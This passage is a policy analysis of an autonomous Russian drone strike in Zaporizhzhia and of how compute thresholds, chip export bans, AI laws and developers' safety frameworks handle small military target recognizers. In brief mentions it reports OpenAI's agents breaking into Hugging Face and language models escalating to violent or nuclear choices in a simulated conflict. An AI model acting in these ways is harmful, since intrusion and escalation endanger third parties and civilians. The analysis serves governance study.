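Video from outside is less reliable, though it can sometimes show that a person was in control. Zala Aero, the Lancet's maker, credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, apparently with AI guiding the last stretch of flight. Ukrainian specialists who reviewed the footage told CSIS that the maneuvers looked more like direct operator control. Video is unlikely to settle a case like Zaporizhzhia, because a drone that flew toward fixed coordinates and one that had picked out a propane tank could hit the same wall in the same way.

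### Later finds in Russian weapons

On August 12, 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin module in the S-71M Monokhrom, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. The agency said the part "may indicate" the use of AI (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*). The missile might use the module to navigate, to home in on a chosen target or to select a target, and its presence alone does not establish which. According to The Insider, markings on the module date it to March 2025.

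ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) also mentions that Russia has begun fitting Geran-2 attack drones with a seeker that detects radar signals, so that they can find and strike Ukrainian air defenses. Israel's Harpy did the same job in the early 1990s. If the Geran-2 searches for radars without an operator, it fits the Pentagon's definition more clearly than the missile does, though it may choose its target without AI.

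In November, the Ukrainian research group Molfar and the technology outlet AIN published *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons," 2026), which describes how little computing power some of these tasks take. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile compares the ground with stored images using an Intel 386, a 1980s processor design, in a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card can now do this. Detecting and classifying targets takes more computing power, but civilian modules like the Jetson Orin are enough.

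According to Molfar, the only step then left to full autonomy is removing the person who confirms the target, which requires no new hardware or software. Molfar also explains that Russia would want to do this because, without a satellite network or a chain of relays, long-range weapons can attack only fixed sites whose coordinates are already known. A weapon that finds its own targets could attack moving vehicles.

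Molfar adds that even a 25 percent error rate would not matter much, because the weapons are cheap and numerous. This is true for the attacker, who could send about 133 drones to get 100 correct attacks. The other 33 would go wrong, and in a city many of those could hit civilians or their homes.

Russia has done this without being a leader in advanced AI. Dubow attributes its progress to heavy investment in narrow uses. CSIS reports that the national AI strategy aims to raise the country's computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030. If an exaflop here means 10^18 operations per second, the computers counted in the 0.073 figure would together need more than four years to perform 10^25 operations. That is roughly the level at which some AI laws begin to apply, and far more than is needed to recognize a propane tank.

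Advanced models can still help people write software for weapons, even if the weapon itself, such as a drone, carries only a small model. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that the American AI company Anthropic identified a group of Russian developers who had used its model Claude to write software for running an autonomous swarm of strike drones.

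### Would a smarter drone have spared them?

Better navigation would probably have made the attack succeed. A drone that could fly around the building might have reached the propane tanks at the gas station, which had people and cars around it that afternoon. The three people who died might have survived, depending on where they were standing, but a fire or a larger explosion could have killed others.

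Better recognition of tanks would not have helped either. The users had sent the weapon to a gas station, and its software had apparently learned to look for the equipment found at one. As far as anyone can tell, the software did not mistake the station for something else, so this was not the kind of false alarm that makes autonomous weapons dangerous on a road full of civilian traffic.

A drone that recognized people could have avoided the victims, but only if its programmers had instructed it to avoid civilians. The same ability would let a drone hunt people. The choice of target suggests that the people who launched the drone did not make avoiding civilians a priority.

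A pilot watching live video might have called off the attack, but this protection depends on the pilot trying to avoid harming civilians. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have documented more than 11,000 Russian attacks on civilians with piloted first-person-view drones since 2024, including 2,010 in the first four months of 2026.

Removing the radio link did create a new danger. Drone detectors pick up radio signals, and the autonomous Molniya doesn't send any. Beskrestnov warned on July 3 that a detector would no longer save people. Jamming doesn't work on it either, so the remaining defense is to shoot it down. People near the gas station on July 6 may have had less warning than they would have had of a piloted drone. The same would have been true of a drone that flew to fixed coordinates and recognized nothing.

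## Compute thresholds for models and for chips

The laws that regulate AI models by training compute would not have covered the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone, even if its developers had worked in California or Brussels. The model was almost certainly far too small. It also did only one job, and an army was using it. Removing only one of these obstacles would not make the laws cover the drone. Export rules on chips come closer. The United States bans sales of the drone's computer to Russia, but because of the destination rather than the chip's performance.

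### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for advanced models than the American state laws do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk." The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable or has as much impact as the most advanced models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

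A much lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions, because the classification ultimately depends on the range of tasks the model can do.

Most of the AI Act has no compute threshold. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and places stricter rules on a list of "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or identifies people remotely from their faces or bodies. Even a tiny model can be high-risk if someone uses it for one of these purposes. The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October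 2026, reports that lawmakers postponed them this year, partly because technical standards were late. The rules for the listed uses now start in December 2027, and the rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws start in August 2028.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold ten times the EU's. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each frontier model they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

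New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers have been able to register since November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models.

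The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Developers had to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, found that no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold by July 2024, though researchers estimated that one model had passed the biological threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

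### How far below the thresholds an image detector falls

An ordinary civilian image detector, a program that draws boxes around the objects in a photograph, gives a rough idea of how much training a target recognizer needs. One popular mid-sized detector needs about 8×10^10 operations to process an image. Its developers trained it on a public collection of about 118,000 everyday photographs, or roughly 1.2×10^5, and ran through the collection 500 times. Training takes about three times as many operations per image as ordinary use does. The network first processes the image, and the computer then works backward through it to adjust its parameters, which takes about twice as many operations again. The total is

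8×10^10 × 1.2×10^5 × 500 × 3 ≈ 1.4×10^19 FLOP.

The EU threshold is about 700,000 times higher.

| Threshold or training run | Operations | Compared with the example detector |
|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 1.4×10^19 | 1 |
| Same detector, 5 million images | 6×10^20 | 40 times |
| EU guide to general-purpose models; former US biological threshold | 10^23 | 7,000 times |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 700,000 times |
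| California, New York and the former US general threshold | 10^26 | 7 million times |

The inputs are uncertain, but not enough to close this gap. Some developers count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, which would double the result. A military developer might also use many more images. The second row is for 500 passes through a collection the size of the Ukrainian defense ministry's 5 million labeled frames, and the total is still about 17,000 times below the EU threshold. If the operations per image, the number of images and the number of passes were each ten times higher than in the original calculation, the total would be 1.4×10^22, still about 700 times below the threshold. The true figure for a drone could easily be lower than the estimate, since many developers start with a public model and retrain it for far fewer than 500 passes.

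Heim and Koessler note that one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip introduced in 2020, can perform 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that speed it would train the example detector in about 13 hours, although a day or two is more realistic because software rarely uses a chip's full capacity. They also estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in rented computing. At the same rate, training the detector would cost about $10, excluding salaries, failed attempts and image labeling, which is likely to be the largest expense.

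Nobody has published the size of the model in the Russian drone. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military uses the same type of module, the Jetson Orin, to run models with millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. The example detector has about 26 million parameters, so it seems a fair stand-in for the drone's model.

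### What a lower threshold would catch

A threshold of 10^19 FLOP would cover the example detector, which was trained on photographs of everyday things such as cars, dogs and chairs. Training takes the same number of operations whether objects are labeled "tank" or "tractor," so the threshold would also cover software that counts cars at a junction, finds weeds in a field or looks for tumors in a scan. A student with one rented chip could cross the threshold in a day or two.

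A training-compute threshold of 10^19 operations would still miss many weapons. The landmine, the Mk 24 torpedo and the original Harpy used no training compute at all. The threshold would also miss some trained recognizers that do well on benchmarks. Training the example detector for 500 passes through the 3,671 training images of the MSTAR radar benchmark would take only about 4×10^17 operations.

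Developers could also stay below the threshold by training less. Heim and Koessler argue that this is largely self-defeating for general-purpose models, because less training compute generally produces a less capable and therefore less dangerous model. That argument is much weaker for weapons, because a recognizer trained with less compute may produce more false alarms, which makes the weapon more dangerous to bystanders.

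The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 is a precedent for treating one field more strictly. It was a thousand times lower than the general threshold and depended on the training data as well as the amount of compute. Heim and Koessler suggest two tests for such a rule: risk in that field should rise with compute, and regulators should be able to supervise every developer the threshold covers.

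They are unsure whether even the biological threshold passes. Specialized biology tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so many laboratories could build them, and the tools' capabilities depend much more on data quality. Researchers have also published little about how these tools improve with more compute.

Target recognition looks like a worse candidate for a compute threshold. Despite its extra training on radar images, SARATR-X did little or no better than an ordinary network in unfamiliar scenes. This is only one model, but it suggests that extra training does not reliably improve recognition in unfamiliar scenes, which is the skill that matters, and is an even less reliable predictor of harm. Any threshold that costs about $10 to cross will also catch an enormous number of people.

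A regulator could exclude most of the civilian models by copying the other half of the biological rule and covering only models trained mainly on military images. With a threshold of 10^23 operations, the rule would still miss the example detector, which falls below it by a factor of 7,000. A threshold of 10^19 would cover the detector, but the type of data would then almost entirely determine which models were covered. The regulator might as well drop the threshold and write a rule about software that recognizes military targets, which would be close to a function-based rule.

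### What the military exclusions leave out

Small size does not exempt a model from the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. However, the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon's *Article 2*, a law firm's copy of the provision). This exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private company.

Recital 24, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, deals with systems that have both civilian and military uses. If a company sells a detector to farmers and an army puts it in a weapon, the Act does not apply to the army's use, whether or not the army modifies the detector. A company that markets one system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act. The Act also applies to a military system if police use it for law enforcement, even temporarily.

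The recital also justifies leaving armies out by describing public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The drafters therefore knew about lethal systems and deliberately left them to other law. The boundary may be hard to apply, though. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, it is difficult to distinguish national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. A government drone searching for armed smugglers near a border could arguably serve either purpose.

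To bring most weapons under the high-risk rules, lawmakers would have to add weapons to the list as well as delete the exclusion. The list covers remote biometric identification, so it might cover a weapon that recognized faces, but it has no entry for one that looks for tanks or fuel tanks.

California and New York have a much narrower exclusion. Their laws cover "catastrophic risk," which includes the risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident through conduct that would be murder if a human did it. The model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." This comes close to describing an autonomous weapon attacking civilians. The California law leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government," and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act contains the same exception. Neither law mentions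 foreign armies, so a developer cannot ignore a risk just because a foreign army would be using its model.

The Zaporizhzhia strike would still fall outside both laws for three reasons. The drone's model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must also be "designed for generality of output," so software that only recognizes targets would not qualify no matter how much compute its developers used. And the attack killed or injured about 11 people, well short of the threshold of 50.

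The next table shows the effects of size and military use separately, assuming that the laws apply where the developer works and that the huge model is general-purpose.

| Rule | Small model, civilian use | Huge model, military use only | Small model in a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption at 10^25 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| EU high-risk list, from December 2027 | Covered if the use is listed | Not covered | Not covered |
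| California and New York | Not covered | Covered, except for risks from lawful federal activity | Not covered |

The last column has the same answer in every row, but for different reasons. California's law doesn't cover an army's small recognizer because it is small and specialized. The EU's high-risk rules don't cover it because they exclude military systems, whatever their size. The recognizer falls outside the EU's compute threshold rules because of both its size and the military exclusion, so lowering the threshold would not bring it under those rules unless lawmakers also removed the exclusion.

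None of these laws can bind Russia's armed forces. To limit a foreign army's AI, a country has to control something the army buys abroad, such as chips.

### Controls based on a chip's performance

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The main rule covers chips in the export category 3A090. Performance thresholds determine which chips belong in that category, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The most important measure is "total processing performance," which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it is working with.

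Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes makes different chips easier to compare. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so they get about the same score either way. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

Under the October 2023 version of the Commerce Department's rule, a data-center chip with a score of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China and many other countries. The A100 scores just above this. Chips that score as low as 1,600 can also need a license if they pack enough performance into a small area, a provision meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips.

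The Jetson Orin is below both numbers. Nvidia advertises up to 275 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the most powerful version, but that speed depends on skipping zeros, which the export formula ignores. Without skipping zeros, the speed is about half as high, which gives a score of about 1,100. This fits Gupta and Reddie's estimate that a Jetson Orin is roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200, which scores about 15,800. The modules in the Russian drones probably score even lower, because they reportedly cost a few hundred dollars and the most powerful version costs considerably more.

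| Chip or threshold | Total processing performance, approximate |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 |
| Main US threshold | 4,800 |
| Lowest score the rule can reach | 1,600 |
| Most powerful Jetson Orin | 1,100 |
| Recent high-end phone | 300 |
| Smallest Jetson Orin, as first sold | 80 |

A lower threshold would have the same problem for chips as for models. To cover every Jetson Orin, it would also have to cover high-end phones and most gaming graphics cards. Even that threshold might be too high. At 30 images per second, the example detector performs about 2.4×10^12 operations per second, around 2 percent of the most powerful Jetson Orin's theoretical maximum. Real programs run well below a chip's maximum, but many weaker processors could run a smaller detector, or the same one on fewer images per second.

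A performance limit also applies equally to all buyers. Ukraine uses Jetson Orin modules in large numbers, according to Gupta and Reddie, so any worldwide limit that kept them out of Russian drones would keep them out of Ukrainian drones too.

### Bans on sales to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States began requiring a license to export a wide range of electronics to Russia, whatever their performance, and its general policy is to refuse. The EU, Britain and Japan have similar bans. These rules cover the Jetson Orin. As a result, a far more powerful chip can be easier to export legally. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of the H200 to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue, while a drone-sized module with a fourteenth of its performance remained off limits to Russia.

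A destination ban can fail because it applies to a sale, and the chip can be resold many times afterward. A manufacturer may sell chips to a distributor in a country where this is legal. The distributor sells them to a smaller trader, who sells them to another, and eventually someone ships them to Russia. The manufacturer may have obeyed every rule and have no way to track the chips after the sale, which Nvidia says is the case for its own modules.

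The modules that Ukraine has found in Russian weapons most likely reached Russia through resale. Markings on the one in the Monokhrom missile date it to March 2025, three years after the bans began, so it cannot have come from a prewar Russian stockpile.

Ansari observes that US chip controls assume someone can verify who is using a chip and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. This is a problem even for data-center chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and which buyers usually need by the thousand. It is a much bigger problem for a cheap module that robotics companies, universities and hobbyists buy all over the world. Russia reportedly launched roughly 2,200 Molniyas of one model in September 2025. If each had carried a $300 module, the modules would have cost about $660,000 in total, an amount that would be hard for customs officers to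 notice in the worldwide electronics trade.

Engineers have proposed chips that would count their own operations to reveal large training runs. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. The counters would be little help in detecting a drone's recognizer, because running it for ten minutes takes far fewer operations than running an ordinary video game for an evening.

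The bans may still be worth having because they probably raise prices, slow deliveries and make it riskier for a Russian manufacturer to depend on one supplier. They are also the only compute rules discussed here that apply to the hardware in the Zaporizhzhia drone, and they apply regardless of its computing speed.

### Whether missing weapons counts as a failure

Heim and Koessler report that the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned in 2024 whether training compute tracks risk at all and warned that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete. Better methods let developers build the same capability with less compute, so a dangerous general-purpose model could fall below a threshold that would once have covered it.

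Gupta and Reddie cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, as a state-of-the-art model trained on chips that complied with US export rules. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training R1's base model took about 3×10^24 operations, or a third of the EU threshold. When a threshold misses a model by this much, regulators can lower the threshold, or the Commission can designate the model.

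Gupta and Reddie object that compute thresholds miss small systems built for one military task. They call the belief that danger grows with the compute behind a language model the "LLM mirage." They cite Ukraine's small models and Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Adjusting a threshold cannot fix this, because the example detector falls below the EU line by a factor of 700,000, and a project like Zhousidun is limited by its supply of labeled pictures rather than by compute.

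Heim and Koessler answered the general form of this objection before Gupta and Reddie wrote. They accept that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, which tends to make it more capable and therefore usually riskier, but each of these relationships is only approximate. They defend thresholds only as a first filter for general-purpose models. Compute is easy to measure in advance, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Models above the threshold should then be tested for capabilities, and the results should determine which safeguards they need.

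They compare this to an EU rule that makes online platforms assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users. Smaller platforms can also do harm, and other laws deal with that. Similarly, Heim and Koessler say that most AI requirements should not depend on compute, and that rules for other kinds of AI partly cover dangerous models below the threshold.

Policymakers wrote the model thresholds with other risks in mind, so it is a little unfair to fault the thresholds for missing a drone's target recognizer. California's legislature said it wanted to track risks from the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies, and it acknowledged that models behind the frontier might need another law later. Executive Order 14110 cited cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to justify its threshold.

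This defense of compute thresholds, however, relies on other laws to catch small dangerous systems. In Europe the most obvious one, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, excludes military uses. Compute thresholds work as a first filter, but AI law lacks the second layer that Heim and Koessler describe when it comes to weapons. International law may supply one, as the drafters of the AI Act assumed.

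Gupta and Reddie's criticism applies better to chips. The October 2022 export controls did aim to slow China's military modernization, so it matters a great deal that a chip well below the threshold can guide a weapon. The controls do little about the kind of weapon that hit Zaporizhzhia, but they have not necessarily failed, because they may still hold back other military work that needs large data centers, such as training models to analyze intelligence.

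They also argue that compute rules are politically fragile because no one has defined the harm the rules are supposed to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that rationed advanced chips among countries. Within four months it announced it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations rather than any judgment about misuse. The H200 decision followed in December. With a clearer definition, officials might have had to explain why the danger had changed, though governments with clear definitions also abandon rules when they become burdensome.

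### Testing systems instead of counting operations

Gupta and Reddie want to replace compute thresholds with tests of what systems can do. They would count an AI system as weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an "asymmetric advantage" in conflict, or if it is immediately capable of either, whatever its developer intended. The definition doesn't depend on size, so it could include a small target recognizer and exclude a huge model with no credible path to misuse.

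Government testers would maintain a set of benchmarks for dangerous tasks. Each benchmark would specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. For target recognition, testers might measure how many targets a system finds in overhead images, and how many of its detections are correct, as the sensor gets worse. Companies that wanted to export powerful chips would have to lend them for testing, and owners of large datasets for generative AI would have to provide a sample. If testers showed that a dangerous task was possible on ordinary chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately.

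The proposed benchmark would produce much better evidence than a count of operations. Testing on a specified chip would show directly whether a small system is dangerous, and testing with degraded sensors would avoid some of the problems that make MSTAR scores misleading. But the tests would quickly show that a module like the Jetson Orin is enough for target recognition, and such hardware would be no easier to control as a result. If the Commerce Department lowered its chip threshold to match, it would be regulating phones and gaming cards.

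A second difficulty is deciding which systems to test. Gupta and Reddie would exclude a crop-monitoring model that needs "substantial retraining" to find military targets, but include systems that need only "low-resource modifications." Computing for a full training run of the example detector costs about $10, so retraining a crop monitor is cheap by that measure. It is expensive only if the developer lacks labeled pictures of military vehicles, so whether a civilian model counts as weaponized could depend on who has access to such pictures.

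Benchmark scores can also understate the danger of a system. A recognizer that often mistakes buses for tanks would do badly on a test of accuracy, so a regulator might conclude that it had little weapons capability. But an army that did not care about hitting buses could still use it. To capture that danger, testers would have to treat a high false-alarm rate as a reason for concern.

Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that companies could tune their systems to the tests, that central testing could become a bottleneck, and that the scheme could put a government's idea of security ahead of preventing harm to civilians. They also say that compute still has some relevance. A Russian drone workshop would have no reason to submit its software to an American laboratory, so the benchmarks may be most promising for a narrower use than Gupta and Reddie propose, such as helping officials decide whether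 to license the export of a finished recognition system.

### Compute limits for military AI alone

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take almost the opposite approach. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Drawing on the history of nuclear arms control, they suggest keeping compute limits but applying them only to military AI, under agreements between countries. Civilian developers would then avoid the harm to innovation and privacy that makes general limits controversial.

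The idea rests on the hypothesis that compute tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. Fujimoto and Benz have not tested it, and they call for research on how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the relationship proved strong, countries could build tamper-resistant systems to monitor one another's military computing.

The evidence so far is against the hypothesis in the case of autonomous weapons. A country could obey a strict limit on military compute and still build landmines, Harpies or drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

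The hypothesis is more plausible for strategic planning. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five large language models play national leaders in a simulated conflict. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. If armies want systems like these to advise commanders, they will need large general-purpose models, and a compute limit could at least restrict who can train them. None of this shows that larger models are more likely to escalate. Fujimoto and Benz also cite a later study of 12 newer models in which better reasoning did not remove the danger.

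Large training runs are also the only ones that foreign inspectors would have much chance of finding. Ansari reports that BLOOM, a 2022 large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity per day during training, and that inspectors could look for such runs by checking a data center's power use or heat. An A100 training the example detector at full speed would use about 5 kilowatt-hours in total, less than many households use in a day. Even for a large run, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, or a military model from a civilian one. Inspectors would need access to the data center or its records, and Fujimoto and Benz concede that countries with advanced military AI currently seem unwilling to allow that kind of transparency.

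## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, have each published a framework that relies on capability thresholds for handling dangerous models. These frameworks do not cover a drone's recognizer because each applies only to the company's own models, and because none of the three companies lists autonomous weapons or targeting among the dangers it tracks. The recognizer's small size alone would not exclude it, since the thresholds are based on capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, explains that the company's safety framework does not depend on the compute thresholds in law.

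The companies' choice of which dangers to cover has also influenced legislators. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes such safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### What each company tracks

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

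| Company | Dangers tracked | Example of a level that triggers action | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research | Meaningful help for a novice in making a known biological or chemical threat | Automated tests with preset scores, then expert studies if needed |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using such weapons | Evaluations and written arguments in regular Risk Reports |
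| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Help that lets actors with low to medium resources cause more expected harm on a severe scale | "Early warning" evaluations, with alerts meant to go off before a model reaches the level |

OpenAI sets two capability levels for each danger. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

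These levels have had practical effects. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and its agents had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI plans to revise the framework, which dates from April 2025.

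Anthropic has loosened its commitments. Its original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI explains. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

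In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe. So far it covers weapons of mass destruction and models that might undermine human control. It does not cover dangers on the scale of a conventional weapon, though they would fit there naturally.

### The nearest thing to a weapons category

Only Anthropic's framework mentions weapons in general. Its threshold for automated research covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. "Weapons development" is one of four examples it gives of such fields, along with energy, robotics and AI.

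For now, however, Anthropic tests only for AI research because, it says, AI research is easier to assess than the other fields and automating it could make all the other threats develop very quickly. The threshold is also very high, so a model could greatly help a small drone workshop long before it could replace a top research team.

OpenAI's "Long-range Autonomy" category covers a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This has little to do with drones. The Zaporizhzhia drone did not need that ability to pick out a propane tank near the end of a route that people had set. "Long-range Autonomy" is also only a research category, which means OpenAI studies the danger but does not yet consider it ready for thresholds.

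### Why a simple drone does not qualify

OpenAI does not explain why it leaves out autonomous weapons, but it publishes five criteria that a danger must meet before the company tracks it. The right-hand column is a judgment about a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

| OpenAI's criterion | Simple autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Plausible: frontier AI enables a path to severe harm | Doubtful, since much smaller models are enough |
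| Measurable: tests can track the potential for harm | Yes, at least in principle |
| Severe: thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not in one attack, but possibly over many |
| Net new: nobody could do it with existing tools and no frontier AI | No |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent it | Yes for each attack, less clearly for a long campaign |

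OpenAI's severity criterion does not specify that thousands of casualties have to come from one event, so a cheap weapon could arguably meet it by being used often enough. Landmines and unexploded munitions, for example, killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, nearly all of them a few at a time.

The "net new" criterion rules out simple drones. It requires that the outcome "cannot currently be realized" without frontier AI, using existing tools (OpenAI's example is tools available as of 2021). The Harpy was about 30 years old by then. OpenAI also counts an old outcome that becomes possible at a new scale, at a new cost or for a new kind of attacker, and a foam drone that picks its own aim point is cheaper than a Harpy. But as far as anyone knows, its makers did not need a frontier model to build it.

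All three companies use some version of this comparison, but with different baselines. Google DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is the best AI models of 2023. Public image detectors and hobbyist autopilots predate all three baselines, so a model's contribution to a simple autonomous weapon would look small against any of them.

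This approach makes sense for a company deciding where to concentrate its safety work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model raises the number of groups able to start a pandemic from two to four, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of starting one that kills a million people. The model adds 2 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 expected deaths per year. If it also raises the number of groups able to build a crude autonomous drone from 200 to 300, and each group kills five people per year, that adds another 100 × 5 = 500. A company with limited time should work on the pandemic risk first, but 500 deaths is still a lot, and the company would need to estimate that number before deciding to ignore the drone risk.

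The comparison also makes the weapons that need the least capability the least likely to appear in a framework, because a new model can add less when a weapon is already easy to build. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, face what OpenAI describes as major physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, but OpenAI keeps them as a research category because the harm would be so great.

### Usage policies

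The companies deal with ordinary weapons mainly through usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model. These rules are function-based, so a ban on designing weapons applies to a request even if the model would do the work badly.

OpenAI similarly handles persuasion outside its framework, having decided that it did not fit the criteria. It relies instead on usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning, and investigates misuse. It also builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about building weapons, and tests whether the models refuse.

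Usage policies are easier to change than a model's abilities. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles to drop a pledge not to work on weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans."

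A supplier can also enforce a usage policy, like any other rule it writes, only against its own customers, and only if it can tell what they are doing. The bigger problem for Anthropic was that a customer refused to accept the rule.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26, because it wanted to keep its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

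In a statement quoted by Built In, Anthropic said it did not believe today's frontier models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons," and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It objected to mass surveillance on different grounds, calling it a violation of fundamental rights. Its position on weapons could therefore change as models improve, but its position on surveillance presumably would not.

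Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, wrote that control over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He added that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

Elected officials are accountable for military decisions in a way that a company is not, and a commander would not want software that stopped working because its maker disapproved of a mission. But manufacturers often tell buyers where a product is unsafe, and Anthropic's claim about weapons was partly that kind of warning.

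"Any lawful use" would also have been a weak limit on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 permits them after a senior review, and the Pentagon can waive the review or rewrite the directive. A contract that relied on the directive would have let the Pentagon change the limit alone, while changing Anthropic's ban would have required both parties to agree.

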